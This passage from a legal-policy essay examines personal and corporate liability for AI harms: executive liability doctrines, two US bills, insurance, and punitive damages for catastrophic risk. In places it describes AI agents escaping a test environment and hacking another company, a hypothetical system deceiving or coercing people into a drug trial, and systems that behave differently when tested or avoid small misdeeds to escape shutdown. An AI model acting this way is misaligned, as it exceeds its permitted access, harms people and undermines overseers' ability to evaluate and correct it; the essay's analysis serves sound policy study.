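An executive is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) that she commits herself or directs others to commit, even if she was acting for the company. In *Frances T v Village Green* (1986), the board of a California condominium made a resident disconnect the outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary, and an intruder then attacked her in the dark. The California Supreme Court held that the directors could be personally liable for their own carelessness. An AI executive who overruled a safety team's specific warning could be liable in the same way. An executive who never heard the warning probably would not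 be, because holding a senior post does not count as taking part in the tort.

It is less clear whether an executive who takes part in a strict liability tort is strictly liable herself. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that directors who lead their company into trade mark infringement, a strict liability tort for the company, are liable alongside it only if they knew the essential facts that made it wrongful. By contrast, in *New York v Shore Realty* (1985), a US federal appeals court applying hazardous waste law held the officer who ran a toxic site liable for the clean-up without proof of fault, because he counted as an operator of the site in his own right. Aguirre's statute would impose strict liability for creating or operating a covered system, so a victim could argue that the chief executive who ran the project "created" it. The statute's gross negligence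 clause implies that she is not strictly liable, but a legislature should state expressly whether she is.

Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners pay its debts. They do so when the owners have abused the company form, for example by mixing the company's money with their own, and when treating the company as separate from them would lead to fraud or injustice. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 US cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, but never against the shareholders of a public company. The doctrine is also aimed at owners, so it would not reach a chief executive with a large salary and few shares.

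Directors owe their own company a duty of oversight. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports major risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Courts call this bad faith, and it is harder to prove than gross negligence. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), after listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. In 2023 a lower Delaware court extended the duty to officers.

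Damages for breach of the duty of oversight go to the company. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight. Insurers, not the directors, paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, and none of it went to the passengers' families.

The strictest route to personal liability is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from US food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company that repackaged other firms' drugs, and some of what it shipped was mislabelled or under strength. In *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew of the problems. It reasoned that Congress had put the risk on people who stand "in responsible relation to a public danger" because customers cannot protect themselves.

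*United States v Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park was fined $250, although he said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court held that the government need only show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not do so. He could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

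A first offence of this kind can now bring up to a year in prison, and courts sometimes imprison people for it. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company, Quality Egg, gave at least 1,900 people salmonella. The owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Each got three months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, but one judge dissented, objecting to prison without proof of a guilty mind.

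Giorgos Tsetis, who holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI, worked under the *Park* doctrine as co-founder of a company that sells hair-growth supplements, which US law regulates as food. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) writes approvingly that the threat of personal liability kept him awake at night and made him look for dangers that no safety checklist mentioned. For AI, he proposes a milder rule, with consequences for leaders who knowingly release a seriously risky system, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. The *Park* doctrine doesn't require knowledge, so his experience supports a stricter rule than the one he proposes.

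### Signed statements and named managers

Another approach is to hold specific executives personally liable for statements they certify. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

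Applied to AI, this would require the chief executive to sign the safety case. She would commit the offence by signing a statement she knew to be false, so prosecutors would not have to wait for an accident or prove what caused it. However, the offence would not cover a leader who sincerely believes a bad safety case, and a leader who knows it is bad can be hard to convict. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

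The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, relies on assigning responsibilities in advance. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but must prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally passed a version that required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but replaced it before the regime began.

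One example involving software comes from the bank TSB, which in 2018 moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, locking many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that a key supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to show that he meant harm or knew that the system would fail. A separate offence covers senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to collapse, with a maximum of seven years in prison.

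| Route | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in a tort | Whatever the tort requires, often negligence | Damages for the victim's whole loss |
| Piercing the corporate veil | No fixed test, but usually fraud or abuse of the company form | Owners pay the company's debt |
| Oversight duty (Delaware) | Bad faith | Damages, paid to the company |
| Responsible corporate officer (US food and drug law) | None | Up to one year in prison and a fine for a first offence |
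| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Knowledge, or wilfulness for the higher maximum | Up to 10 years and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | Failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine, ban from the role |
| Causing a bank to fail (UK) | Awareness of the risk, and conduct far below what is reasonable | Up to seven years in prison |

The British model would probably suit AI best, because any argument over who is responsible happens before an accident. But it needs a regulator that knows the companies well enough to approve their statements of responsibility, and Aguirre wants liability to work before such a regulator exists.

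### Indemnities and insurance

An executive who loses a civil suit may pay nothing herself. Delaware law lets a company indemnify her, meaning pay her judgments, settlements and legal fees, if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving the company's interests. A grossly negligent executive can meet both conditions, for example if she rushed to release a model because she honestly thought the company needed it. Wilful misconduct is harder to indemnify, but most cases settle before a court finds any, and her fellow directors, or lawyers they choose, then usually decide whether she acted in good faith.

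Directors' and officers' insurance covers most of what the company cannot reimburse. It pays when the company is bankrupt, and Delaware allows companies to buy cover even for liabilities that the law forbids them to reimburse. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but typically only after a final judgment, so an executive who settles keeps her cover.

Suppose an executive has $200 million and expects to make another $6 million from launching a model. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the launch will lead to a judgment large enough to take everything she owns. Her expected loss is $10 million, so she cancels the launch. If the company and its insurer will cover all but $20 million, her expected loss falls to $1 million and she goes ahead. To stop her, the statute would have to leave her exposed to more than $120 million. If she thinks the chance of such a judgment is one in a thousand,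 her expected loss is only $200,000 even with no coverage, so she would launch however strictly the statute limited insurance.

For personal liability to matter, a statute would have to forbid the developer, its parent company and its investors from reimbursing a liable executive or director. It would also have to forbid insurance against the liability, whoever buys it, and any bonus that makes up for the payment. Germany's experience shows why the ban would have to cover insurance that executives buy themselves. Since 2009, German law has required management board members of public companies to bear at least 10% of any loss themselves, up to a limit of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay. But they may buy separate insurance for that share, and many do.

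Other precedents stop companies from covering their executives' penalties. British financial rules forbid a firm to pay a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on its staff. In the US, Sarbanes-Oxley lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) take back a chief executive's bonus if misconduct at the company led it to restate its accounts, even if the chief executive wasn't responsible for the misconduct. A federal appeals court ruled in *Cohen v Viray* in 2010 that companies may not indemnify executives against such repayments. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins of CSK Auto returned $2.8 million, though the SEC never accused him of wrongdoing.

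A complete ban on insurance would hurt victims, because the insurer's money is often most of what they can collect from an individual. It could also let a lawsuit bankrupt an executive who had done nothing wrong, which would be unfair. It is probably better to let the company and insurers pay the victims and the defence lawyers, and to take a separate sum from the executive, such as several years of bonuses and shares, that nobody may reimburse. Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence, which is one reason campaigners keep calling for criminal liability.

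### Proving intent when an agent does the hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, is the obvious criminal law for a case like the Hugging Face break-in. According to Johnson, federal prosecutors who use it must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company.

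Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not bring a charge under the current statute. He also doubts that amending it would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, thinks prosecutors have more room. In his view, only the first company whose agents escaped could say it didn't know they could do so, and after several incidents, another one is at the very least "knowing". Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm traces the difficulty to an intent requirement written for human perpetrators.

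Bailey seems right about the current statute. Kajunju shows that a company knows its agents might break in somewhere, but the Act deals with a particular break-in. Knowingly running a risk is recklessness, and even the Act's provision on reckless damage applies only if the access itself was intentional. Prosecutors might have a stronger case against an executive who strongly suspected that a test was attacking outsiders and told her staff not to look, because courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

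It is harder to convict an executive than her company. Suppose one engineer notices strange traffic leaving a test environment, and another knows that somebody left an internet connection open. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company. This does not attribute the engineers' knowledge to a chief executive who had heard neither fact.

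An agent can also spread a crime across people who do not know they are committing one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent that is given a lawful goal by its user and hires gig workers online to carry out steps of an illegal plan. The workers think they are running errands, the user never asked for a crime, and the law does not recognise a guilty mind in software. Krook proposes closing this liability gap partly through strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

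*Park* shows that US courts will accept an offence of that kind when the penalty is small, but they are much less likely to accept one with a long sentence. In *Staples v United States* (1994), the Supreme Court read a knowledge requirement into a firearms statute that did not mention one, partly because the offence carried up to 10 years in prison. A legislature may therefore have to choose between an offence that is easy to prove and one with a penalty that frightens people.

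### Two bills in Congress

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to amend the hacking statute. It would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

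Both tests depend on fault. The developer test is easier to meet than the "reckless design" standard Hawley had announced two days earlier, because "reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are negligence terms. American criminal law seldom punishes ordinary negligence, so defence lawyers would attack that wording first.

If the bill had applied to the Hugging Face incident, the prosecution could easily have shown that OpenAI knew its agents could hack. The trial would have been about whether the test environment was reasonably secure, with experts on both sides and no settled standard. Aguirre wants to avoid this dispute through strict liability. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

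Murphy has said that executives could face jail if their products do damage. But the reported provisions name operators and developers, and a developer is normally a company. Unless the definition includes the people who run the company, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular executive took part in or assisted the offence. Federal and state attorneys general could also prosecute attempts and conspiracies, but those charges normally require intent, which is missing when an agent escapes by accident. Adding a sentence to the provisions that adopts the responsible corporate officer doctrine would do more to expose executives to prosecution.

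#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September would punish people for building certain AI systems, whether or not those systems hurt anybody. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive domains or tasks, and AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar published earlier that month also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

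The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. That threshold is about half of Aguirre's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that these companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or significantly help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

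Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says this applies only "in some cases". Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk explains that this legal action dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Both penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or get round the bans.

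Dissolution is so severe that the government might hesitate to impose it. In 2002 prosecutors won a conviction against the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for obstructing justice in the Enron case. The firm, which had about 28,000 US employees, collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Prosecutors became noticeably warier of convicting large companies after that. Directors of a trillion-dollar AI developer might reasonably guess that no government would dissolve it, but they could be less confident of avoiding jail themselves.

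The sponsors' summary does not specify what mental state the individual offence requires. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the federal offence of making an atomic weapon applies only to people who do so knowingly. Following *Staples*, a court would probably require proof that the executive knew the facts that brought her system within the ban. That knowledge is simple to prove for the pause, because she knows how much computation she has bought, but difficult to prove for superintelligence, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has finished training it.

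The companies' own publications could help prove what their leaders knew. The same press release quotes earlier promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop or halt development if their systems became too dangerous. An executive who signed such a policy and then continued development past its limit would struggle to claim that she had not recognised the danger.

#### Harm or development as the crime

Suppose a chief executive thinks her system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the penalty is 20 years in prison when the system causes a disaster, her expected sentence is under 18 hours, even if she is certain she would be convicted. If the penalty is 20 years for building the system, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the government will catch and convict her, her expected sentence is six years. The second penalty, like the one in ControlAI's draft ban, does not depend on her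 opinion of the system's safety.

A development offence also means that prosecutors don't have to prove causation. But it requires a definition that can be applied before any harm occurs, inspectors who can find secret projects, and acceptance that it will punish some people who would never have hurt anyone. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. That objection is stronger against the 10^25 pause, which would stop a lot of ordinary work, than against a ban on systems that can disempower humanity.

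Both kinds of law could exist together, as in Aguirre's proposal to combine liability with caps on computation, and a computation limit is clear enough to support a criminal offence. The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it.

### Evidence on deterring executives

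The best evidence that personal liability changes behaviour comes from nineteenth-century banks. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) studied New England between 1867 and 1880, when a banker could lose his household's wealth if his bank failed. New state laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law passed, so the economists could compare bankers who had more to lose with those who had less. Banks run by the protected men borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich. The extra risk-taking did not visibly increase local investment.

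Modern studies are harder to interpret. In 2001 Nevada gave directors and officers unusually broad protection from lawsuits. Michal Barzuza and David Smith (2014) found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Much of the gap arises because companies with something to hide choose Nevada, although they also found some evidence that the law itself encouraged misreporting.

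Sarbanes-Oxley had mixed results. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after 2002 companies manipulated their accounting entries less but manipulated real business decisions more, for example by cutting research to meet a profit target, which auditors find harder to challenge. Executives of AI companies might likewise stop making false statements about dangerous tests and run fewer of the tests. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) found that US companies also cut research and capital spending relative to British and Canadian ones. Neither study can isolate the effect of personal penalties, because the Act changed auditing and company boards at the same time.

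A 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found that punishment alone had no consistent deterrent effect, while combinations of inspection, education and penalties did better. This fits the British regime, where a manager deals with the regulator for years before any fine. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated that regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their own regulator favourable answers.

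These studies concern bank losses and false accounts, which happen often enough for executives to see colleagues caught. Nobody can measure how the threat of prison affects a decision that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The New England result is still encouraging, because depressions were also rare and the bankers who could lose their homes prepared better for one.

### Scapegoats, secrecy and cautious managers

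When the sociologist John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a 1984 book, some told him that their companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who took the legal risk for a few years in return for a promotion. AI companies could use a chief safety officer in the same way. A statute can prevent this by naming the chief executive as responsible, and the British regime goes further by requiring somebody to be responsible for each important area. But a statute can't stop prosecutors from choosing the easier target. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of covering up a data breach. At his sentencing, the judge asked why prosecutors had not also charged the former chief executive, who had known that Uber paid the hackers.

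Concealment is a more serious problem for AI safety. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident and let outside researchers read the transcripts. Executives who could go to prison for what the transcripts showed would have listened to their lawyers and published much less. They would also have a reason to avoid learning about dangers, since most personal liability depends on what they knew. *Park* addresses this by making executives liable whether or not they knew. To encourage disclosure, a legislature could promise lighter treatment to leaders who report an incident promptly and make hiding one a separate crime. It could also bar the use of safety investigators' reports against individuals, while still allowing their use against the company.

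Personal liability may also drive away the people one would most want in charge. S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen (2021) studied a legal change in India that exposed independent directors to personal liability, and found that it deterred people from serving, especially at companies with a high risk of litigation. If the same happened at AI companies, leaders who feared a disaster would resign and be replaced by people who thought one nearly impossible. The threat of liability would have less effect on these new leaders because they would not expect to face it.

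A supporter of stopping AGI could answer that a company should not build a system if it cannot find anyone willing to sign the safety case. This is a good answer if the law requires a signature before training begins, but a weak one if executives are liable only after harm occurs, because a confident replacement can then start work at once.

Finally, "gross negligence" is vague in a field with few settled practices. Surgeons know roughly what an extreme departure from normal care looks like, but AI developers still disagree about how to test for deception or isolate a model that can hack. Cautious executives may avoid useful work because they cannot tell what counts as gross negligence, and juries may find it too readily after a disaster. Tsetis's examples are easier to judge, because ignoring a safety team's written warning or lying to a regulator is serious misconduct whatever the technical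 standards turn out to be. A legislature could begin with an offence limited to such acts and add broader duties as standards develop. The offence would punish few honest mistakes, but it would not cover careful, sincere executives who are overconfident, and their systems could do just as much damage.

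## Harms larger than the defendant can pay

However strict a liability rule is, a court cannot collect more from a company than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves him owing $100,000 exactly like one that leaves him owing $30,000. In general:

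expected liability = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size, *A* is the defendant's assets, and "min" means the smaller of the two.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the public is $50 billion. A developer worth $200 billion can pay no more than that, so its expected liability is only $2 billion, and it will build the system for any profit above $2 billion.

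The developer will also spend too little on safety. Suppose $1.5 billion of extra testing would halve the risk. The testing would save the public an expected $25 billion but the developer only $1 billion, so under strict liability the developer skips it. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives such a developer a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would treat the testing as reasonable care, a developer that does it escapes liability and saves the full $2 billion, which is more than the testing costs. But the developer still builds the system, and Aguirre's main aim is to prevent that.

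The developer also has no reason to make a ruinous accident less severe. A safety measure that reduced the damage from the $5 trillion disaster to $500 billion would save the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Trout examined whether the leading developers could have paid $20 billion in mid-2025, which he took as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have. Many start-ups probably could not, since their main assets were algorithms and skilled staff, who can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors had stayed calm. To his surprise, he concluded that racing and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than inability to pay does. That may be true for a $20 billion accident, but a $5 trillion one would bankrupt any of these companies.

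A company can also deliberately leave less for accident victims to collect by paying out its profits, putting the risky work in a small subsidiary, or borrowing against its data centres. Borrowing has this effect because lenders with collateral collect before victims do.

Legislators could try to make more money available to victims by requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may exclude some poorer companies from an activity they should be allowed to pursue. Campaigners against AGI might not mind that, but no realistic minimum would approach $5 trillion. Under "shared residual liability", a proposal published by Lawfare, the other frontier developers would pay what the responsible one could not. Five developers with $200 billion each could pay a total of $1 trillion,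 a fifth of the harm.

If the disaster destroys the courts or kills everyone, the developer pays nothing. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that in almost every US state, a wrongful death claim compensates survivors for their own losses but not for the value of the dead person's life. The legal damages for a quick and painless extinction could therefore be zero, since there would be no survivors to compensate. He doubts that a court would take this reasoning that far, but it shows how far existing rules are from putting a monetary value on such a risk.

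### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that courts can still handle. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had already argued that punitive damages should make up for harms that escape lawsuits. If victims win compensation for only one accident in four, each award should total four times the loss. Weil extends the idea to disasters that have not happened and that nobody could sue over if they did.

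Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some fall ill and sue. The developer presumably believed that the system would behave properly, and could not have been sure that the failure would be this mild. Weil would make the developer pay for the patients' injuries and also for the worse outcomes it had risked.

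He gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the punitive damages due to one victim.
- *N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for.
- *CP* is the compensation for this victim's own loss.
- *CT* is the total expected harm that courts could make the developer pay for.
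- *EP* measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer reduces the risk of this kind of accident. It is 1 if halving one halves the other, and 0.2 if halving the accident risk cuts the catastrophe risk by only 10%.
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the accidents courts could deal with.

Suppose a deployment carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe (roughly a million deaths, at the $10 million per life that US regulators use) and a 1-in-100 chance of a $50 million accident with a single victim. The expected cost of the catastrophe, *N*, is $1 billion, and the expected compensation for the accident, *CT*, is $500,000. There is only one kind of accident, so the last fraction is 1. If the accident happens, the punitive damages are $1 billion × ($50 million / $500,000), or $100 billion, which is 2,000 times the compensation. At a 1% chance of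 the accident, the developer's expected punitive damages are $1 billion, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe.

Weil later describes *CT* differently, as the harm the system has actually done. In this example that would be $50 million, so the award would fall to $1 billion and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million, a hundredth of the risk it created. Only the first definition therefore achieves his aim.

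The last fraction shifts punitive damages toward accidents that resemble the catastrophe. Suppose there are two kinds of $50 million accident, each with a 0.5% chance. In one, an agent escapes its controls, and *EP* is 1. In the other, it miscalculates refunds, and *EP* is 0.2. The average *EP* is 0.6, so the punitive damages are about $167 billion for the escape and $33 billion for the refund error. The expected total is still $1 billion, but the developer gains much more from preventing escapes than from preventing refund errors.

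The developer must be able to pay these awards, or Shavell's problem returns. A developer with $200 billion can pay $100 billion, but charging it for the system with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm is much harder. That system's expected harm is $50 billion, and courts could recover it through awards of at most $200 billion only if smaller accidents had at least a 25% chance of happening. The method is therefore weakest for the most dangerous systems, and Weil accepts that the award would be too big to collect if the chance of catastrophe were very high, such as 50%.

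### Limits on punitive awards

US courts would not allow a $100 billion award in this case today. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a developer that took every known precaution has shown neither. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says courts could apply strict liability to AI without changing the rest of tort law, but could not drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone. He therefore expects that removing that requirement would need legislation.

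A legislature could remove that requirement, but the Constitution would still limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million of actual damages. The court declined to set a fixed limit but said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would satisfy due process, as the Federalist Society recounts. In *BMW v Gore* (1996), the court voted five to four to reject an award 500 times the plaintiff's possible injury, according to FindLaw. The ratio in the example is four times as high. At a ratio of nine to one, the punitive damages would be $450 million, and the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million, less than half of 1% of the $1 billion it ought to bear.

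The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993). The Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the company's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. In the example, a court might therefore count the 1-in-10,000 chance that the catastrophe would have killed this plaintiff, valued at $1,000, but not the danger to a million others.

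Bonino's *The U.S. Supreme Court and Punitive Damages* explains that *State Farm* also restricts punishment for conduct unlike the conduct that injured the plaintiff. This is less of a problem for Weil, because the same deployment creates the risk of both the accident and the catastrophe, and his formula favours accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe.

Weil thinks a statute might overcome much of the due process objection by giving developers fair notice of what they could owe, but notice would not resolve the problem raised by *Williams*. A legislature might do better to impose a civil penalty payable to the state, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply. A penalty would also avoid giving $100 billion to the victim of a $50 million accident. Weil suggests that some of the money could go elsewhere, and Oregon already takes most of each punitive award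 for public purposes.

Legislation would also be difficult to pass. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes this will change if they begin to consider banning advanced AI, because making companies pay for harm would then look moderate. In February 2026, he was still proposing punitive damages for uninsurable risks, alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance (Harvard College, 2026).

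### Whether small accidents come first

Weil's method works only if developers expect smaller accidents before a catastrophe. The accidents don't have to happen, as long as the prospect of paying for them changes what developers do. He gives two reasons to expect them. A system with a narrow goal may have no reason to avoid getting caught once it has achieved the goal, and a system with larger goals may try something and fail.

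The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because it did damage that a court could easily price. It suggests that loss of control can appear in small ways first, at least with systems of that ability.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system able to plan that far ahead would have a reason to avoid small crimes that could get it shut down. Misuse is also a problem for the method, because a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen may cause no related accident beforehand, so there would be no earlier lawsuit in which a court could award damages for the risk. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter enough where near misses are rare, and he isn't sure that any politically viable policy would do much better in those cases.

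Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. The formula corrects for this only while the developer can pay the full award. If the developer in the example halves the chance of the $50 million accident, the award doubles to $200 billion and the expected cost stays at $1 billion. But if it cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, the award rises to $1 trillion. The developer can pay only $200 billion of that, so its expected cost falls to $200 million while the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

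### Developers who doubt the danger or expect to win

Punitive damages have one advantage over ordinary strict liability in that they can better deter leaders who are confident that their system is safe. Under Weil's rule, the award depends on the court's estimate of the probability of catastrophe rather than the chief executive's. If she accepts that the $50 million accident has a 1% chance of happening, and expects a court to put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, her company's expected cost is $1 billion, however unlikely she thinks the catastrophe is. This advantage disappears if she expects the court to share her doubts. If she thinks it will put the probability at 1 in a million, the expected cost is only $10 million.

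Weil's main answer to overconfidence is compulsory insurance, because a cautious insurer would then have to accept the risk too. He also says that no policy short of an outright ban can solve the case in which a system looked safe given everything anyone could have known and then killed everybody.

Very large potential profits can also keep liability from deterring a developer. Weil imagines a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss of life is worth $80 billion, so charging the developer in full would outweigh its expected gain of $50 billion. But if courts could impose that charge only after a smaller accident, and such an accident had a 10% chance of happening, the award would have to be $800 billion. A developer with $200 billion would expect to pay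 only $20 billion, less than its expected gain, and would go ahead.

Competition makes this worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe would harm both players, no matter which of them caused it. Suppose, for example, that AGI costs $100 billion to deploy, has a 90% chance of earning the winner $1 trillion, and has a 10% chance of costing each player $20 trillion. Deploying first has an expected value of minus $1.2 trillion. If the rival would otherwise deploy with the same risk, waiting has an expected value of minus $2 trillion, so each player races. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so its size doesn't affect the choice. Tan argues that even serious accidents short of extinction would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain.

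Damages do not cancel out, because only the player that deployed owes them. In this example, they would have to exceed $8 trillion to make waiting more attractive, and no developer could pay that much. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty would then be due while courts still existed. Tan's equations multiply the deposit by the chance of failure, but a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose the deposit, so just over $800 billion would be enough here. That is still an enormous sum, and Tan accepts that a company might rationally give it up for total strategic dominance.

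Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets. Shavell's model counts only the assets, so companies should be more careful than it predicts. But leaders who believe that the winner of the AI race will decide humanity's future may accept a high risk of bankruptcy, and prison is the more serious threat to them. One reader of Weil's summary worried that a company might gain control of the future before a court could finish the case.

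### Estimating the risk from one system

To calculate the award, a court needs a defensible estimate of the catastrophic risk that a particular system posed when its developer trained or deployed it. Surveys about AI in general cannot provide that estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is able to do it and the chance that it would do it if able. Their total for the expected harm would be a minimum, because the list will be incomplete.

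Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a system can take control of a power grid, and a 1-in-2,000 chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying these gives the 1-in-10,000 chance in the earlier example. Evaluators can learn a good deal from tests about what the system can do, but their estimate of what it would do is much harder to defend. They would need about 6,000 realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 2,000. Even then, a system that recognised the tests might behave differently outside them. They would also need to know how closely small accidents and catastrophes are connected, which nobody has measured.

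In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls estimating the risk a "formidable epistemic challenge", but replies that every policy on AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate. That is true, but a legislature can justify a cap on computation with a rough judgement that the risk is too high, whereas a punitive award requires a specific figure. An estimate ten times too high makes the award ten times too large. Tran considers both the probability and severity of AI harms indeterminate. If they are, there may be no single defensible figure.

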